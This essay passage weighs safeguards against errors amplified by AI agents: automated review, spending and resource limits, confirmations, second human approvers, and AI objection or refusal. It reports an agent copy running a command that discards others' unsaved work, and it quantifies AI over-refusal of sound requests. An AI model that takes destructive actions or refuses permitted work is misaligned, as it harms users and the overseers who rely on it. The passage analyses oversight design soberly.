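The same AI that extends people's reach can also advise them, forecast the results of their plans and catch their slips, so the argument has to account for both effects. An assistant that compared a client's $58 million order with a $444 billion basket, or a 620,000-won prize with 620,000 bitcoins, should easily spot the mistake. Slips like these have a clear right answer, and AI may well reduce them more than any amount of training people would.

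Advice helps less against overconfidence, because people who are wrongly certain see no reason to ask for it. Leeson and Kerviel would also have been unlikely to describe their positions honestly to an assistant if their banks could read the conversations. Making criticism automatic solves part of this problem. Sumner had two reviewers look for flaws in every change, whether or not it worried him. A firm could do the same for large decisions, as long as the decision-maker cannot rerun the review until it is favourable.

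Another reply is that AI speeds up repair as well as damage. That is true, but the two do not cancel out. Suppose an error does *r* of damage an hour, people take *D* hours to notice it and *F* hours to fix it, so the total is *r*(*D* + *F*). If AI makes both the damage and the repair *k* times as fast, the total becomes

$$kr\left(D+\frac{F}{k}\right)=r\,(kD+F)$$

If an error takes one hour to notice and five hours to fix, and AI makes both the damage and the repair ten times faster, the total damage rises from 6*r* to 15*r*, where *r* is the original damage per hour. Faster repair offsets faster damage only during the repair itself. The error does ten times as much damage before anyone notices it, so AI has to speed up detection too to keep the total from rising.

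AI can help people find and repair some faults quickly. Bun's developers now run a program that feeds unusual inputs to parts of Bun around the clock. It passes any failure it finds to Claude, which proposes a fix for a person to review. By July 2026 this had led to around 15 proposed fixes. But the program finds only faults that show up as failures, and a mistaken goal may look like success for years. Fast repair also doesn't help once money has been paid to strangers or a missile has been launched.

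AI could also spread reach over millions of people instead of concentrating it in a few, so that their separate mistakes partly average out. This is a good reason to worry less about the typical user than about someone like Sumner. But people who consult the same few models may go wrong together, as the four companies that relied on Irregular did.

Suppose again that a thousand people have one unit each, but each person now has a 1% chance of losing it every year. A shared AI adviser prevents four-fifths of these independent errors, but it has a flaw with a 0.1% chance each year of misleading everyone at once. The expected yearly loss falls from 10 units to about 3. But the chance of losing all thousand units at once, which was practically impossible before, is now about 2% over twenty years. Whether the adviser is worth that risk depends on whether the thousand people could recover from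 such a loss.

### Limits and confirmations

A limit on what an agent can spend, change or reach caps the loss even if nobody notices the error, but it also blocks worthwhile large projects. Sumner's port used about $15,000 of computing a day, so a company that capped agents at $5,000 a day would have stopped it. A limit that rises in stages does less harm. Sumner started with three files before running the agents on all 1,448, and he merged the finished code well before its general release.

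Limits work better when a system enforces them. About two minutes into the full run, one copy of Claude ran a command that discards unsaved work, while others were setting aside and restoring files that other copies were using. Sumner added an instruction forbidding such commands, which was apparently enough. Later, some tests used so much of the machine that he wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'", and he set hard limits on memory and processor use. Those limits didn't cover disk space, and the machine still ran out of it and crashed several times.

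Requiring confirmation before an irreversible act takes less effort, but only if there are few such acts. The agents saved their work 6,502 times during the port. If Sumner had spent a minute approving each save, he would have needed about 108 hours, or nearly ten hours a day, and he would surely have stopped reading long before the end, like the Citigroup trader faced with 711 warnings. He kept the important confirmation, the decision to merge, for himself.

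It can also be hard to say what counts as irreversible. Deleting the only copy of a file clearly does, while publishing a rumour or closing a factory might, depending on what people think matters and how much of it they can restore. A programmer can list the commands that delete data, but no list will cover every lasting harm that an agent could do by ordinary means, such as sending an email.

### A second person

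A second human approver can question the goal itself, which tests and spending limits cannot do. Two-person rules in nuclear command show that this approval adds little unless the approver has time and an independent source of information. At the company He and colleagues studied, people would have to write nearly twice as many commented reviews as they did in April 2026 to bring the share of pull requests with written comments back to 39%. A company could instead reserve human review for the changes that could do the most damage, and He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review.

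Kahn warns that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security and even make accidents more likely. In her example, when a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the computer sets the angle more reliably than an elite pilot. According to the Navy's manual, the pilot "should attempt to remain out of the loop" while watching closely. American policy on military AI accordingly calls for appropriate levels of human judgement, without requiring direct human control of every action.

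The example is persuasive about execution, because a catapult launch has one right outcome and the computer can do it better. But the computer doesn't decide whether the aircraft should take off or what it should attack. Human approval seems most worthwhile when someone is choosing the goal, and least worthwhile for the thousands of small steps that a machine performs more accurately.

### AI that objects or refuses

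An agent could also challenge the request. The mildest form is an objection, in which the agent explains what looks wrong and then does as the user decides. This takes a few seconds and should catch many slips, because someone who has typed the wrong unit will usually be glad to hear about it. It is a weak safeguard against overconfidence, since the people who most need to listen are the most likely to ignore the objection.

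Refusal is a firmer check, but it makes the AI's errors matter too. Suppose users make 1,000 requests and 10 of them are serious mistakes. The AI refuses 8 of the 10, but it also refuses 5% of the 990 sound requests, which is about 50, so only about one refusal in seven is correct. The refusals are still worthwhile if the average mistake does more than about six times as much harm as the average sound request does good. Requests that could kill people or bring down a bank easily meet that condition, but most spreadsheet requests probably don't, so it would be a mistake to use a single threshold for refusing all requests.

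The AI's judgement about which requests to refuse comes from its developer, through training and written rules. A user who approves a bad plan damages what that user controls, while a developer who writes a bad rule affects every user, including those whose plans were sound. The developer may not hear about the mistake for a long time, because the refused work never happens. Refusal therefore replaces many possible errors by users with one possible error by the developer that has far greater reach.

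An AI that lets its user correct it gives people a way to recover when the AI is wrong. An AI that refuses because it thinks it knows the user's interests better than the user does removes some of that protection, and it will be just as firm when its reasoning is bad. But an AI that never refuses will carry out a catastrophic order as readily as a sensible one.

An AI's case for refusing is strongest when the harm would be irreversible and would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. When only the user would bear the loss and could survive it, a clear objection seems enough. Many decisions fall between these, such as a fund manager's bet with clients' money. For those, I would rather rely on a spending limit the clients had agreed to than on the AI's opinion of the trade.
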